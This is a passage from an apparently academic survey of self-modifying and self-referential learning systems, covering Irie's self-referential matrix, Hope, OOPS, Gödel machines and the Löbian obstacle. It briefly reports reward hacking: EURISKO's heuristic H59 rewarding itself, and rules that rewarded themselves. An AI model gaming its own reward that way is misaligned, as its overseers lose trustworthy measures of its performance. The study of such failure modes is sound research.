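With two inputs and one output, the matrix has two columns and six rows: one row for the output, two for the key, two for the query and one for β. Irie and colleagues left φ off the input in their image tests, and doing the same here keeps the arithmetic simple. For the input (1, 0), the matrix returns its first column, which in the table below gives *y* = 1, *k* = (1.1, 0), *q* = (0, 1.1) and β = 0. Softmax turns the key into (0.75, 0.25) and the query into (0.25, 0.75), and σ(0) is 0.5.

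| Row | Before | Old value | New value | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 1.0, 4.2 | 1.8 | 3.4 | 1.6, 4.4 |
| Key, first entry | 1.1, −0.5 | 0.7 | −0.1 | 0.8, −0.6 |
| Key, second entry | 0.0, 1.6 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.3, 1.7 |
| Query, first entry | 0.0, 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0, 0.0 |
| Query, second entry | 1.1, 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1, 1.1 |
| Learning rate (β) | 0.0, 1.6 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.3, 1.7 |

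For the output row, the old value is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 4.2 = 1.8 and the new value is 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 4.2 = 3.4. The difference is 1.6, and multiplying it by the learning rate of 0.5 gives 0.8. Multiplying that by the key changes the row's two weights by 0.6 and 0.2.

The self-change has altered both what the layer does and how it learns. If the input (1, 0) comes again, the output is now 1.6 instead of 1. The next self-change will also be different, because the key has become (0.8, 0.3), which softmax turns into (0.62, 0.38), and the learning rate has gone up from 0.50 to 0.57.

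The steps also combine into one formula:

*W*ₜ = *W*ₜ₋₁ [*I* + σ(βₜ)(φ(*q*ₜ) − φ(*k*ₜ)) φ(*k*ₜ)ᵀ],

where *I* is the matrix that leaves everything unchanged and ᵀ turns a column into a row. Each update only mixes the columns that are already there, so what the matrix can become depends heavily on how it starts. Two rows that start out equal stay equal, as the second key row and the learning-rate row do in the table. Irie and colleagues in practice gave the output, key, query and learning-rate rows a separate learning rate each, which lets them drift apart. The formula also shows how the matrix can leave itself alone: if the key and query are the same, nothing changes.

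### Tests on images and games

Irie and colleagues first tested the matrix on few-shot learning. The network received one or five labelled images from each of five new classes, then had to classify another image using only the changes it had made to itself. With one example per class, it got 97.4 per cent right on handwritten characters from the Omniglot collection, compared with 97.2 for DeltaNet. On the photographs of Mini-ImageNet, both scored 47.0 per cent with one example per class. With five, the self-referential matrix scored 61.4 and DeltaNet 62.7. For the photographs, the self-referential network had 3.6 million trainable weights and DeltaNet had 5.5 million. HyperTransformer, a method designed for few-shot learning, scored higher than both on the photographs, with 53.8 per cent for one example per class and 67.1 for five.

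Changing the slow weights brought no clear gain on a single kind of task. Irie and colleagues expected it to matter more when the task changes, so they switched between characters and photographs partway through a sequence. When the photographs came second, the self-referential matrix scored 53.3 per cent on them and DeltaNet scored 50.4. The lead was almost the same, 53.5 to 50.7, when the photographs came first, before any switch, so better adaptation to the switch doesn't seem to explain it. On the characters, the lead grew from 0.1 points when they came first to 0.7 when they came second. The advantage may come mostly from handling two kinds of image with one network.

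The last test used six video games from ProcGen, which generates new stages automatically. One network learned all six games over 300 million steps and then played stages it had not seen before. The self-referential part was between a large vision network and the output, and the vision network did not modify itself. The table shows normalised scores across the games.

| Network | What changes during play | Training stages | New stages |
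|---|---|---|---|
| Self-modification removed | Nothing | 27.0 | 15.3 |
| LSTM, a standard recurrent network | Activity only | 28.3 | 15.7 |
| DeltaNet | Fast weights, by a fixed rule | 35.0 | 18.6 |
| Self-referential matrix | The matrix and its own rule | 34.6 | 20.0 |
| Self-referential matrix, reset every 50 steps | The same, but only briefly | 28.5 | 16.1 |

If we treat the models in the table as successive levels of learning to learn, fast weights with a fixed rule add 3.3 points on new stages, and a rule that changes itself adds another 1.4. On the training stages, the fixed rule adds 8.0 points and the self-changing rule lowers the score by 0.4. We would expect this pattern if most of the gain came from the first level. But the scores on new stages had a standard deviation of 1.5 to 2 points across runs and sets of stages, so the 1.4 could easily be chance. DeltaNet, which has the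 fixed rule, also differs from the self-referential matrix in structure and size.

The comparison also trained each network for the same number of steps, although DeltaNet processed about 2,300 steps per second and the self-referential matrix about 1,700. Under the rule of equal computing time, DeltaNet should get about a third more training, which might remove the difference.

### One good rule, or learning to learn to learn?

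The matrix can change all of itself while the network runs, but gradient descent sets its starting values, and the network discards the changes at the end of each sequence or game. A fixed outer level therefore remains, as it did in 1993. Gradient descent may have found a starting matrix that contains one good update rule. In that case, the changes to the key, query and learning-rate rows would do little or serve as extra memory.

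The experiments can't be used to tell these possibilities apart, because removing self-modification altogether takes away learning during play as well as any learning about learning. A better test would freeze only the rows that control the updates and let the output rows keep changing. Irie and colleagues found that the learning rates stayed between 0.50 and 0.65 during the games, out of a possible range of 0 to 1, so the network hardly varied how strongly it changed itself. It could still have varied where and in what direction it made changes, since those depend on the key and query. Irie and colleagues describe these as first experiments on familiar tasks and say that measuring self-improvement will require new ones.

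Kirsch and Schmidhuber raise the more basic problem that a large enough recurrent network with fixed weights can imitate any self-referential network. It stores a copy of the self-referential network's changing weights in its memory and applies the same updates to them, so it gives the same outputs for every sequence. It can therefore also learn to learn to learn, in its memory. If gradient descent sets the starting values in both cases, being able to edit its own weights doesn't let a network compute anything new, though it may make training easier. Evidence for higher levels of learning therefore has to come from how the network behaves, not from its design alone.

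### Removing the outer optimizer

The equivalence doesn't hold without gradient descent, because a recurrent network's fixed weights would then have no way of getting good values, while a self-referential network can at least change all of its own weights. Other researchers have tried to reduce the role of the outer optimizer with learned optimizers that train themselves, but Kirsch and Schmidhuber eliminated it.

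In their method, *fitness monotonic execution*, a single randomly initialised network starts modifying itself using a version of the rule above. After every 1,000 steps, the program stores the resulting network and picks a stored one to run next, strongly favouring those that have earned more reward per step. Randomness in the network's choices and in the task makes copies of the same network develop differently, so the stored versions form a branching family. The program sorts recent versions into 100 performance bands so that the few good ones are still likely to be picked when there are many poor ones.

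The experiments compared self-modification with hill climbing, which adds random noise to the weights and keeps whatever scores best. In a choice between two levers, one that always gave a reward of 1 and one that always gave 0, self-modification found the better lever after about 40 rounds, no sooner than hill climbing. On Cartpole, in which the learner has to keep a pole upright on a moving cart, self-modification improved faster than hill climbing and eventually balanced the pole for about 100 steps. In another test, the good and bad levers swapped places at random times, and only networks that received the reward as an input learned to switch.

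Kirsch and Schmidhuber think the faster progress on Cartpole suggests that the program had selected good ways of modifying itself as well as good players. That would be a gain at level 2. But an outer-product update makes more organised changes than random noise, so it might have been the better improver from the start. Zhou and colleagues ask for a test that starts an old and a new improver from the same system, which could separate the two explanations. The networks were also tiny, with three layers of 32 units.

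Like the outer-product networks, the networks in *Hypernetworks That Evolve Themselves* (2025) do without an outer gradient. They generate weights for other networks and also alter the parameters of their own copies, with evolution replacing gradient descent.

### Hope

In *Nested Learning*, Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025) at Google brought self-modification to language models with over a billion weights. They started from a limitation of the Transformer, the standard design for language models. A Transformer multiplies each token (a word or piece of a word) by matrices to produce a key, a value and a query, and these matrices stay fixed after training. In the first layer, the word "bank" therefore gets much the same key, value and query in a text about rivers as in one about money.

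Their model, Hope, replaces some of these fixed matrices with small networks called memories, which change as the model reads. The main memory stores what the text contains. Other memories produce the keys, values, learning rate and forgetting rate that control how the main memory learns. Each memory also produces its own target from the current value, and the model shifts the memory towards that target.

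The connection with the 2022 matrix is easiest to see in an image model built on the same design. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VisionHOPE*, use single matrices as memories, whereas Hope uses two-layer networks. Each memory *M* then changes by

*M*ₜ = *M*ₜ₋₁ [αₜ*I* − ηₜ(*k*ₜ − *v*ₜ)*k*ₜᵀ − ηₜ*k*ₜ*k*ₜᵀ],

where η is the learning rate, *v* is the value and α sets how much old content to keep. Without the last term, which clears out what the memory already holds for that key, this is the combined formula for the 2022 matrix with the value in place of the query and some forgetting added.

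Irie and colleagues' matrix must finish each update before starting the next, which makes training slow on long texts. Hope processes text in chunks. It computes all the keys, values and learning rates for each chunk in parallel, using the memories as they stood at the start of the chunk. The model's way of learning is therefore slightly out of date by the end of each chunk, but training on billions of tokens becomes practical.

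Behrouz and colleagues trained models with 1.3 billion weights on 100 billion tokens. Hope averaged 58.0 per cent on a set of reasoning and language tests, compared with 56.8 for Titans, the Google design it builds on, and 53.4 for an improved Transformer. Transformers were still better at looking up details from a text, scoring 71.4 on one such test to Hope's 65.9.

Unlike Titans, Hope both modifies itself and has a chain of memory blocks that update at different speeds, so the researchers changed one part at a time. In the table, perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better.

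| Version of Hope | Perplexity | Reasoning accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 12.24 | 58.1 |
| Keys produced by a fixed matrix | 13.77 | 56.9 |
| Values produced by a fixed matrix | 13.90 | 55.1 |
| Queries produced by a fixed matrix | 12.19 | 57.4 |
| No chain of memory blocks | 13.04 | 57.3 |

Holding the keys or the values fixed, which determine how the memory changes, hurt performance much more than holding the query fixed, which only determines what the model reads out. This is better evidence for a gain at level 2 than the game scores were, because the rest of the model stays the same. Repeated runs would make it stronger, since the table gives a single figure for each version.

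In *Nested Learning*, a "level" is any part of a model that updates at its own frequency. Behrouz and colleagues report that models with more levels did better on long documents and at learning to translate two unfamiliar languages in sequence. But those models used ordinary attention in place of the self-modifying part, and the added levels were memory blocks that updated at different frequencies. A block that remembers for longer doesn't necessarily improve how another block learns, so these results don't measure the gain from a meta-level.

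Tests on simple formal languages, such as deciding whether a string contains an odd number of ones, are also easy to overinterpret. Hope and the 2022 self-referential matrix got every answer right, while the Transformer and DeltaNet failed several tasks. But the LSTM, whose weights don't change as it reads, also got every answer right. The tasks therefore seem to require keeping track of a running state, which a network can do without learning to learn.

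### The same comparison in images

VisionHOPE gives the cleanest comparison of a fixed and a changing learning rule. It scans an image in four directions and updates its memories as it goes. Peng and colleagues trained versions in which the main memory still adapted to each image, but some or all of the memories that control its learning stayed the same for every image. They tested these versions on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

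VisionHOPE classified 81.7 per cent of images correctly when everything that controls learning was fixed within an image. Letting only the learning rate and forgetting adapt raised this to 81.9, and letting only the keys and values adapt raised it to 82.0. Letting all of them adapt raised it to 82.3, so changing the rule added 0.6 points and removed about 3 per cent of the fixed version's errors. Each version again has only one figure, so the order of the small differences may not mean much. Two rival models of similar size, which adapt to each image by a fixed rule, scored 81.6 and 81.8, about the same as VisionHOPE with its rule fixed.

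Self-reference also made training unstable. The memories produce the keys and learning rates that control their own next update, so an update that enlarges them can cause the next one to enlarge them further. A memory that grew by 10 per cent at every step would be nearly 14,000 times as large after 100 steps. When Peng and colleagues removed their cap on the size of self-generated updates, the numbers in the model grew out of control early in training. They proved that no memory can grow in overall size during a scan if the cap and a second limit are in place, and the model cannot edit either limit. Lenat also had to prevent EURISKO from editing some code, though his problem was rules that rewarded themselves.

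Some networks described as self-modifying change their weights by a rule that stays fixed. *AutoHebb* (Levine, van Dijk and Kay, 2026) pairs a main network with a control network, which receives the main network's activity and a signal showing whether its last answer was right. The control network produces a single number that strengthens, weakens or reverses changes to some of the main network's weights. After learning that A ranks above B and B above C, the main network could infer that A ranks above C. But gradient descent sets the control network's weights beforehand, and they don't change while the main network learns. In the terms used here, AutoHebb has a learned improver at level 1 and nothing that improves it.

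### A language model that edits its own weights

These networks all change themselves using a formula built into their design. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) instead asked an open language model with 27 billion weights to work out the changes by reasoning. The model received its graded answers to practice mathematics problems and could write code to read and alter its weights. It could also run itself up to 20 times to test an edit, but the software blocked it from using gradients or optimizers.

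The model's best edit raised its accuracy on 490 new problems by 6.6 points, to 63.8 per cent. Many of its failures had come from running out of space, and the edits made these less common. On one problem, it had repeated the same sentence 549 times without giving an answer. In the first eight sessions in which the software checked an edit on reserved problems, the model withdrew five of its edits. Two of the other three brought statistically significant gains. Smaller models from the same family did much worse. The one with 2 billion weights made no edit, and those with 4 and 9 billion made edits that broke them.

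Each session started from the original weights, and the original model did all the editing. Although the same model served as base learner and improver, which looks like a very direct form of self-reference, an edited model never got to edit itself, so the gains could not build on one another. The 6.6 points therefore measure how good the original model was as an improver at level 1. To look for a gain at level 2, Fan and colleagues would have to let the edited model do the editing in the next session.

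## Does provably optimal self-improvement leave higher levels anything to gain?

None of the self-modifying systems described so far is guaranteed to make the best available changes. Another line of research starts from problem solvers that no other method can beat by more than a proven limit. If the base learner has such a guarantee, improvers above it would seem to have little left to gain, though how much depends on what the definition of "optimal" leaves out.

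### Searching through every program

Levin search, which Schmidhuber and colleagues used in their 1997 maze experiments, dates from 1973. It works on problems whose answers are easy to check, such as finding the factors of a large number. In its basic form, it runs all possible programs side by side and gives each program of length *l* bits a fraction 2⁻ˡ of the running time. If one of these programs would take time *t* on its own to produce and check a correct answer, the search takes at most about 2ˡ × *t*.

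If a 20-bit program could solve a problem in one second, Levin search would take up to a million seconds, or 12 days. For a 40-bit program, it would take up to 35,000 years. But this slowdown, a factor of 2ˡ for a program of l bits, stays the same as the problems get larger. If the best program takes four times as long whenever the input doubles in length, so does the search. Levin search is therefore optimal up to a constant factor.

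An even simpler search gives the first program on a list every second step, the next program every second remaining step, and so on. Levin's search divides its time more cleverly. But Hutter (2002) points out in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* that Levin's search is itself a program, so it appears somewhere on the simple search's list and receives a fixed share of the steps. The simple search is therefore slower by at most another constant factor.

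The same argument applies to any better search program, even one that took several levels of learning to produce, so higher levels can gain only a constant factor by this standard. In *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver*, Schmidhuber accepts that learning from earlier problems therefore brings no benefit in this sense, but he notes that constant factors can still matter, since the last runner in an Olympic 100-metre race may also be only a constant factor slower than the winner.

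### Hutter's fastest algorithm

Levin search needs a quick way to check answers, and many problems have none. Marcus Hutter, then working with Schmidhuber, replaced the check with a proof. His algorithm starts with a program that solves the problem, however slowly, and runs three processes at once. The first uses 10 per cent of the time to search all possible proofs for any showing that a program always gives the same answers as the original and finishes within a stated time limit. The second, also with 10 per cent, calculates these limits for the current input. The third uses the remaining 80 per cent to run the program with the lowest limit found so far.

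For any program *p* with a provable time limit *t*ₚ(*x*) on input *x*, the algorithm's total time is at most

5 · *t*ₚ(*x*) + *d*ₚ · (time to calculate *t*ₚ(*x*)) + *c*ₚ,

where *d*ₚ and *c*ₚ do not depend on the input. Hutter gives the example of multiplying two *n* × *n* tables of numbers. The usual method takes about 2*n*³ steps, and a cleverer one takes a number proportional to *n*²·⁸¹. He did not know whether some method needs only about *n*² log *n*. If one exists and has the necessary proofs, his algorithm takes at most about five times as long on large enough tables, even though nobody has discovered the method yet. The proofs matter because, by Blum's speedup theorem, some problems have no fastest program at all.

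The constant *c*ₚ can be enormous. If the proof about *p* is *L* bits long, *c*ₚ is 40 × 2ᴸ⁺¹ multiplied by a term that grows as *L*². For a proof of 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters of text, 40 × 2ᴸ⁺¹ alone is about 10³⁰³ steps. The algorithm also restarts its proof search for every new input. Schmidhuber remarks that constants above 2⁵⁰⁰, or about 10¹⁵⁰, don't even make sense in this universe. An improver that reduced these constants would be extremely valuable, but its changes wouldn't count as improvements under a standard that ignores constant factors.

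### Learning to search faster

Schmidhuber's 2002 *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver*, or OOPS, is designed to reduce these constants by learning from earlier tasks. When it solves a task, it permanently stores the program that solved it. On the next task, it spends half its time on programs that begin with the most recent successful one and half on fresh programs. Either kind can call stored programs, or copy and edit them. OOPS runs each program while still writing it, one instruction at a time, so early instructions can change the search for the rest of the program by altering the probabilities of later instructions.

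If a program has probability *P* and solves the task in *k* steps, OOPS needs at most about 8*k*/*P* steps, apart from some hardware overhead. Splitting its time, repeatedly doubling its time limit and undoing the effects of failed programs each contribute a factor of two. This guarantee is more informative than one that ignores constants, because it includes the extra search time needed when a program is improbable. Experience can reduce that time by making useful programs more probable. Unlike the adaptive Levin search used in the 1997 mazes, OOPS does not change the probabilities of existing programs when it stores a new one.

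Schmidhuber tested OOPS on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle that requires moving a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, more than a billion for 30 disks, but a short program can generate the moves for any *n*. Starting from scratch, OOPS could not solve the puzzle for more than three disks within a week.

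He then trained it on an easier task, writing *n* ones followed by *n* twos for every *n* up to 30. In about 0.3 days, OOPS found a short program that calls itself and works for any *n*. Two to three days later, it found a general program for the Towers of Hanoi. Solving all sixty tasks, including the 30-disk puzzle, took about four days.

The Hanoi program had ten instructions. The first three raised the probabilities of the instructions in the stored program for ones and twos, and the other seven solved the puzzle. The first three made those seven about 690,000 times as probable. But the search also had to find the first three, which had a probability of 0.003, so the complete program was only about 2,000 times as probable as the seven instructions alone. Schmidhuber puts the speedup at roughly a thousandfold, from several years to a few days, though he calculated the longer time without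 running that search.

Here the base learner is the search for a Hanoi program, and the three-instruction opening is an improver at level 1. The search found this improver, but the rules for finding improvers stayed the same, so the thousandfold speedup is a gain from level 1. Schmidhuber also helped OOPS by writing the instruction that raises probabilities and making that instruction more likely in advance.

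A person could have made a better adjustment with hindsight. Allowing only the seven instructions the puzzle needs, and making them equally likely, would have made the solution another 13,000 times as probable without any training on an easier task.

Schmidhuber expected useful pieces of old programs to become harder to find as programs accumulated. OOPS also has to undo the effects of every failed program, which a robot in the real world often can't do. And if the aim is to maximize reward over a whole lifetime, testing a single strategy would use up that lifetime. The Gödel machine avoids this problem by proving that a strategy is better before adopting it.

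### Inside a Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a computer that runs two programs. One is a problem solver that interacts with the environment and can start out as any ordinary learning method. The other is a *proof searcher*, which looks for provably useful ways to rewrite the software, including the proof searcher itself. The goal is to maximize a *utility function*, usually the machine's expected total reward over the rest of its life.

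The proof searcher derives theorems from axioms, which are statements assumed to be true. Some axioms describe the hardware and how each operation changes the memory. Others give the resources each computation uses, the reward attached to each input, and whatever the designer knows about the environment, which may be only a range of probabilities. The axioms also include ordinary arithmetic and probability theory, the utility function, and the machine's own initial software. The software can contain this description of itself without circularity because a program can print its own text.

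A version of Levin search tries out programs that write proofs. They can extend a proof only by adding an axiom, applying a rule of logic to earlier lines, or recording what is currently in the memory, so they cannot write an invalid one. They also write a candidate rewrite, called *switchprog*. The search succeeds when it proves a *target theorem* of the form

*u*(switch to *switchprog* at time *t*₁) > *u*(do not switch at time *t*₁),

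where *u* is the utility. If the machine does not switch, it carries on with its present software, which keeps looking for other rewrites.

Once the machine has a proof, it checks that there is still time before *t*₁, waits until *t*₁ and runs *switchprog*. *Switchprog* can overwrite all the software, including the axioms and the utility function. Any change to the utility function has to be an improvement under the current one, so the machine can't just give itself more reward, the way EURISKO's heuristic H59 did.

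### One comparison for every level

Schmidhuber proves that every such rewrite is *globally optimal*, meaning that starting the rewrite now has higher utility than waiting for the proof searcher to produce an alternative. The proof assumes that the utility function can be written in the formal language and that the axioms are consistent. Not switching includes the option of finding a better rewrite later, so if waiting for that rewrite were worth more, the target theorem would be false and the machine could not prove it.

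For example, suppose a machine has 1,000 hours left and earns one unit of reward per hour. If it keeps its current code, then after 600 hours its proof searcher will find a way to double that rate, for a total of 600 + 2 × 400 = 1,400 units. One possible rewrite raises the rate to 1.1 units per hour immediately but deletes the proof searcher. The machine would not adopt this rewrite, because it would earn only 1,100 units.

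Another rewrite leaves earnings unchanged but speeds up the proof search, so the doubling comes after 200 hours. The total is then 200 + 2 × 800 = 1,800 units. The machine adopts this rewrite if it can prove that the rewrite is better, even though the change only speeds up the search for further improvements. The success-story algorithm could have undone the same change before it increased earnings.

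The utility of a rewrite covers everything the machine does afterwards, including how it rewrites itself again. If the faster search led to a still better search method, the extra reward would also count towards the 1,800 units. A proof that the first rewrite is useful therefore takes account of all the later rewrites it affects. Schmidhuber describes all the meta-levels as collapsing into one because a single comparison covers what every level would contribute.

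### How soon, and how much?

The theorem covers only rewrites that the machine has already proved useful. If it never finds a proof, it never rewrites itself and the theorem still holds. The proof searcher begins with the same large constant as Levin search. If a proof-writing program takes one second but has a probability of one in a trillion, the searcher may need more than 30,000 years to reach it. Schmidhuber expects the machine to reduce this constant by rewriting its own search, which he sees as its main advantage over Hutter's fixed algorithm. However, the original searcher must find the first such rewrite, and nothing ensures that it does so within the machine's lifetime.

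The gain can also be any size. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, the best strategy is to press a lever repeatedly. A machine that begins with a slow, general learning method might quickly prove that it should start pressing. In a task this simple, it might even delete its proof searcher, since further improvements would not be worth the computing time. Level 1 would then have provided the entire gain. In a different environment, each rewrite might make a larger gain possible. The optimality theorem holds in both cases, so it can't be used to predict whether gains shrink from level to level.

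The guarantee also depends on the axioms being true of the world. Axioms can be consistent but false, and the machine may then make a harmful rewrite on the basis of a valid proof. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) argues that proofs about an environment are no more reliable than statistical calculations, because they rest on assumed probabilities. Schmidhuber answered a similar concern by saying that researchers already prove theorems about learning under uncertainty. His machine could do the same, but its conclusions would still depend on the probabilities it was given.

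*On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) raises the related question of whether a learner still does well on new cases after modifying itself. Work on proof-based designs has left this question open.

### Improvements without proofs

Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Schmidhuber accepts that his machine must therefore ignore some useful rewrites. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) makes this limit more precise by proving that no automatic gate that always reaches a decision on an update can accept every real improvement while rejecting everything else.

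Their proof uses an update that runs the gate on itself. The update answers its task incorrectly if the gate accepts it and correctly if the gate rejects it, so the gate's decision is wrong either way. Adding randomness doesn't solve the problem, and hiding the gate's code only makes such an update harder to construct.

A gate that requires proofs never accepts a bad update if its axioms are true, but Moser and colleagues show that it misses infinitely many good ones. A computer that ran forever could list every update that has a proof, but no computer could list every real improvement. Confirming that an update is better may require establishing that the old program would never have finished, and there is no general method for doing that.

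Schmidhuber argues that such results matter little to a machine that will face only a limited number of events, and that if a rewrite has no proof, people can't do much with it either. The first point is reasonable, although a proof that exists may still take too long to find. The second is less convincing, because people often adopt an unproven method after seeing it work. A machine that misses infinitely many improvements may also lose very little reward if it can prove that others are just as good. So even if we know that a machine misses some improvements, we can't tell how much reward it loses.

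### Trusting a successor

Rewriting the proof searcher raises a further problem. Suppose a Gödel machine could replace its searcher with a slightly different one that uses the same axioms. The new searcher would make its own rewrites whenever it proved them useful. The old searcher could easily show that the replacement is safe if it could prove that everything provable from its axioms is true.

Löb's theorem prevents a consistent formal system from proving that whatever it proves is true. As *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) explains, the theorem applies to any formal system at least as powerful as the standard axioms of arithmetic. If such a system can prove "if *X* is provable, then *X* is true", it can also prove *X*. A system that could prove that conditional for every *X* could therefore prove every statement, including false ones. Yudkowsky and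 Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, call this difficulty the *Löbian obstacle*. They study agents that approve the construction of very similar agents, which then do the same, like tiles in a repeating pattern.

One way around the obstacle is to give the successor weaker axioms, which the original agent can prove trustworthy. But that successor then needs a still weaker successor, so each agent can prove less than the one before. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) notes that the tiling paper contains two ways to build an endless sequence of agents in which each can justify activating the next and none falls below a chosen level of reasoning power. Designers could also restrict which parts of its own code a machine may rewrite.

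The obstacle seems most serious for the rewrites that would produce gains at level 2 and above. A machine that changes only its problem solver keeps the same proof searcher, and much of the benefit comes directly from better results on the task. If it changes the proof searcher instead, the benefit comes from rewrites that the new searcher has yet to find. Even a faster searcher helps only if it is better to act on its proofs sooner. The collapse of levels combines all these benefits in one comparison, but it doesn't make them equally easy to prove.

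The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, continued this line of work. Its 2015 report *Vingean Reflection*, by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, studies how an agent can reason reliably about future versions of itself. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) finds that the standard logics of knowledge and belief run into the Löbian obstacle, and proposes two that avoid it.

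*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) builds on Stuart Armstrong's observation that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities instead of certainties, and sketches conditions under which such agents would preserve their properties over time. Schmidhuber had also suggested a probabilistic version of the Gödel machine, partly because real hardware makes errors. These results concern whether an agent can trust its successor, and don't show how much better the successor would be.

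### Attempts to build one

Bas Steunebrink and Schmidhuber published a paper in 2012 on steps towards an actual Gödel machine. In MIRI's interview *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming* (2013), Steunebrink still described building one as "ongoing work". He said programmers had once used self-modifying code to save memory but had largely given it up because it caused so many errors. He thought automated reasoning was becoming good enough for a machine to decide for itself when, where and how to change its code.

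Amin, in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, makes a similar case based on recent progress in language models and proof-checking software. She proposes requiring self-modifying programs to provide a proof with each change. Better tools for finding proofs would shorten the wait for a first rewrite, though people would still have to supply accurate axioms about the environment.

*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a program in which a language model inspects and improves itself. The paper argues that this program is equivalent to a Gödel machine and has the same optimality guarantee. If so, its guarantee, like the Gödel machine's, sets no deadline for finding a useful rewrite and no minimum gain from one.

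### Statistical certificates instead of proofs

The Darwin and Huxley-Gödel machines replace proofs with test scores. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, also rely on tests but limit the chance of ever accepting a change that brings no improvement. Their system compares each proposed version with the current one on fresh test cases, and adopts the new version only if the evidence that it is better is strong enough.

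The limit applies to the whole run. If the total permitted risk is 5 per cent, test number *k* may use 5/[*k*(*k* + 1)] percentage points of it. The first test gets 2.5 points, the second 0.83 and the third 0.42, and the total never exceeds 5 however many tests are run.

In one experiment, Wu and colleagues trained an image classifier and then tried three learning rates for further training. In 25,000 comparisons, only the best new version was right 3,941 times, and only the old one was right 954 times, so the system adopted the new version and trained three more from it. The best of these had looked slightly better during development, but in fresh comparisons only it was right 401 times, and only its predecessor was right 405 times, so the system rejected it.

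This caution takes extra computation. In a simpler test with numerical calculations, a quick screening rule accepted at least one harmful change in 76.5 per cent of runs. The statistical gate accepted none in 2,000 runs and raised the final success rate from 75.8 to 77.7 per cent, but it needed about nine times as many evaluations. An ordinary 5 per cent test for each change did as well with slightly less computation.

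The shrinking error allowance also makes later improvements harder to accept. In one simulation, a small real improvement had a 28.7 per cent chance of passing an ordinary 5 per cent test, but only a 4.6 per cent chance if it came tenth in the sequence under the shared limit. Wu and colleagues prove that, if the evidence from each test is limited in a certain way, the system will eventually stop accepting changes. Progress can therefore slow because of the acceptance test, even if the improver keeps finding equally good changes. Gathering more evidence for each test can avoid this.

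Tests with a time limit can also hide a loss of ability. Moser and colleagues describe a program that solves ten tasks correctly but too slowly to get any credit. Each update makes it fast enough on one task but unable to solve another. After five updates, its score has risen from 0 to 5, while the number of tasks it can solve given enough time has fallen from 10 to 5. A test with a longer time limit would reveal the loss, so they recommend running one occasionally.

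Statistical certificates also lack the feature that allowed the Gödel machine to collapse its levels, because they compare two versions on a chosen measure that leaves out what each version would go on to discover. A change that only improved later self-changes would fail the comparison unless the measure captured that benefit. The system also can't rewrite its own evaluator or error limit.

Wu and colleagues describe a way to test an improver by running the old and new training procedures many times and comparing the models they produce. Comparing a single model from each procedure isn't enough, because one run may have gone well by chance. The approval they completed was for a trained model, and their earlier experiments with repeated training runs did not produce enough evidence to certify a better procedure.

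## What do general arguments predict about the gain from each further level?

The optimality theorems don't determine the size of each gain. There are reasons from statistics, compiler design and the economics of decision-making to expect smaller gains at higher levels, but a theorem about computation suggests that improvement may never end. These arguments aren't specific to any one learning machine, but each depends on assumptions that a real learner may not meet.

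### Less information reaches the top

Suppose the temperature forecaster now serves many towns, and each needs its own correction because some lie in valleys and others on the coast. Corrections for towns in the same region vary around a regional value, and the regional values vary around a national one. Statisticians call this structure a *hierarchical Bayesian model*. The base learner learns a town's correction. Level 1 learns the regional value, which gives the base learner a better starting point in a new town. Level 2 learns the national value, which gives level 1 a better starting point in a new region.

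The national value θ₃ affects a day's reading *x* only through the regional value θ₂, and θ₂ affects it only through the town's correction θ₁. Under the *data-processing inequality*, the reading therefore can't carry more information about a distant link in this chain than about a nearer one. To see why, write *I*(*x*; θ) for the information that the reading carries about θ. There are two ways to add up its information about θ₁ and θ₂ together:

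*I*(*x*; θ₁) + *I*(*x*; θ₂ | θ₁) = *I*(*x*; θ₂) + *I*(*x*; θ₁ | θ₂).

The bar means "once we know". Once we know the town's correction, the reading gives no further information about the region, so the second term is zero. The last term can't be negative, so *I*(*x*; θ₁) is at least as large as *I*(*x*; θ₂). The same reasoning applies to every layer above.

Prem Goel and Morris DeGroot studied this decline in information in 1981. I. J. Good, who had earlier described the ultraintelligent machine, also thought that assumptions at higher layers have less effect on the answers. Similarly, Chandra and colleagues found that taller stacks of adjusters depended less on the number at the top. But assumptions at higher layers can still matter. In one common model, a seemingly neutral assumption about the spread between groups puts infinite weight on a spread of zero, so the calculation gives no valid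 answer.

Suppose the national value has a variance of 1 before any data arrive, and each step down to the reading adds another 1. The regional value then has a variance of 2, the town's correction 3 and the reading 4. If all the distributions are bell-shaped, the information about a layer, in bits, is half the base-2 logarithm of the reading's variance divided by the variance it would still have if we knew that layer:

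*I*(*x*; θ₁) = ½ log₂(4/1) = 1

*I*(*x*; θ₂) = ½ log₂(4/2) = 0.5

*I*(*x*; θ₃) = ½ log₂(4/3) ≈ 0.21

One bit halves the typical error of an estimate. A single reading therefore halves the error for the town, but reduces it by only 29 per cent for the region and 13 per cent for the nation. Learning one bit about the region takes readings from three of its towns, and learning one bit about the nation takes at least nine readings, each from a different region.

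The best objection is that a higher layer usually has more data available, because many tasks share it. The table shows how much we can learn about the two upper layers from 100 readings, each from a different town.

| Source of the 100 readings | Bits about any one of these regions | Bits about the nation |
|---|---|---|
| 100 towns in one region | 3.33 | 0.49 |
| 10 towns in each of 10 regions | 1.78 | 1.61 |
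| 1 town in each of 100 regions | 0.78 | 2.55 |

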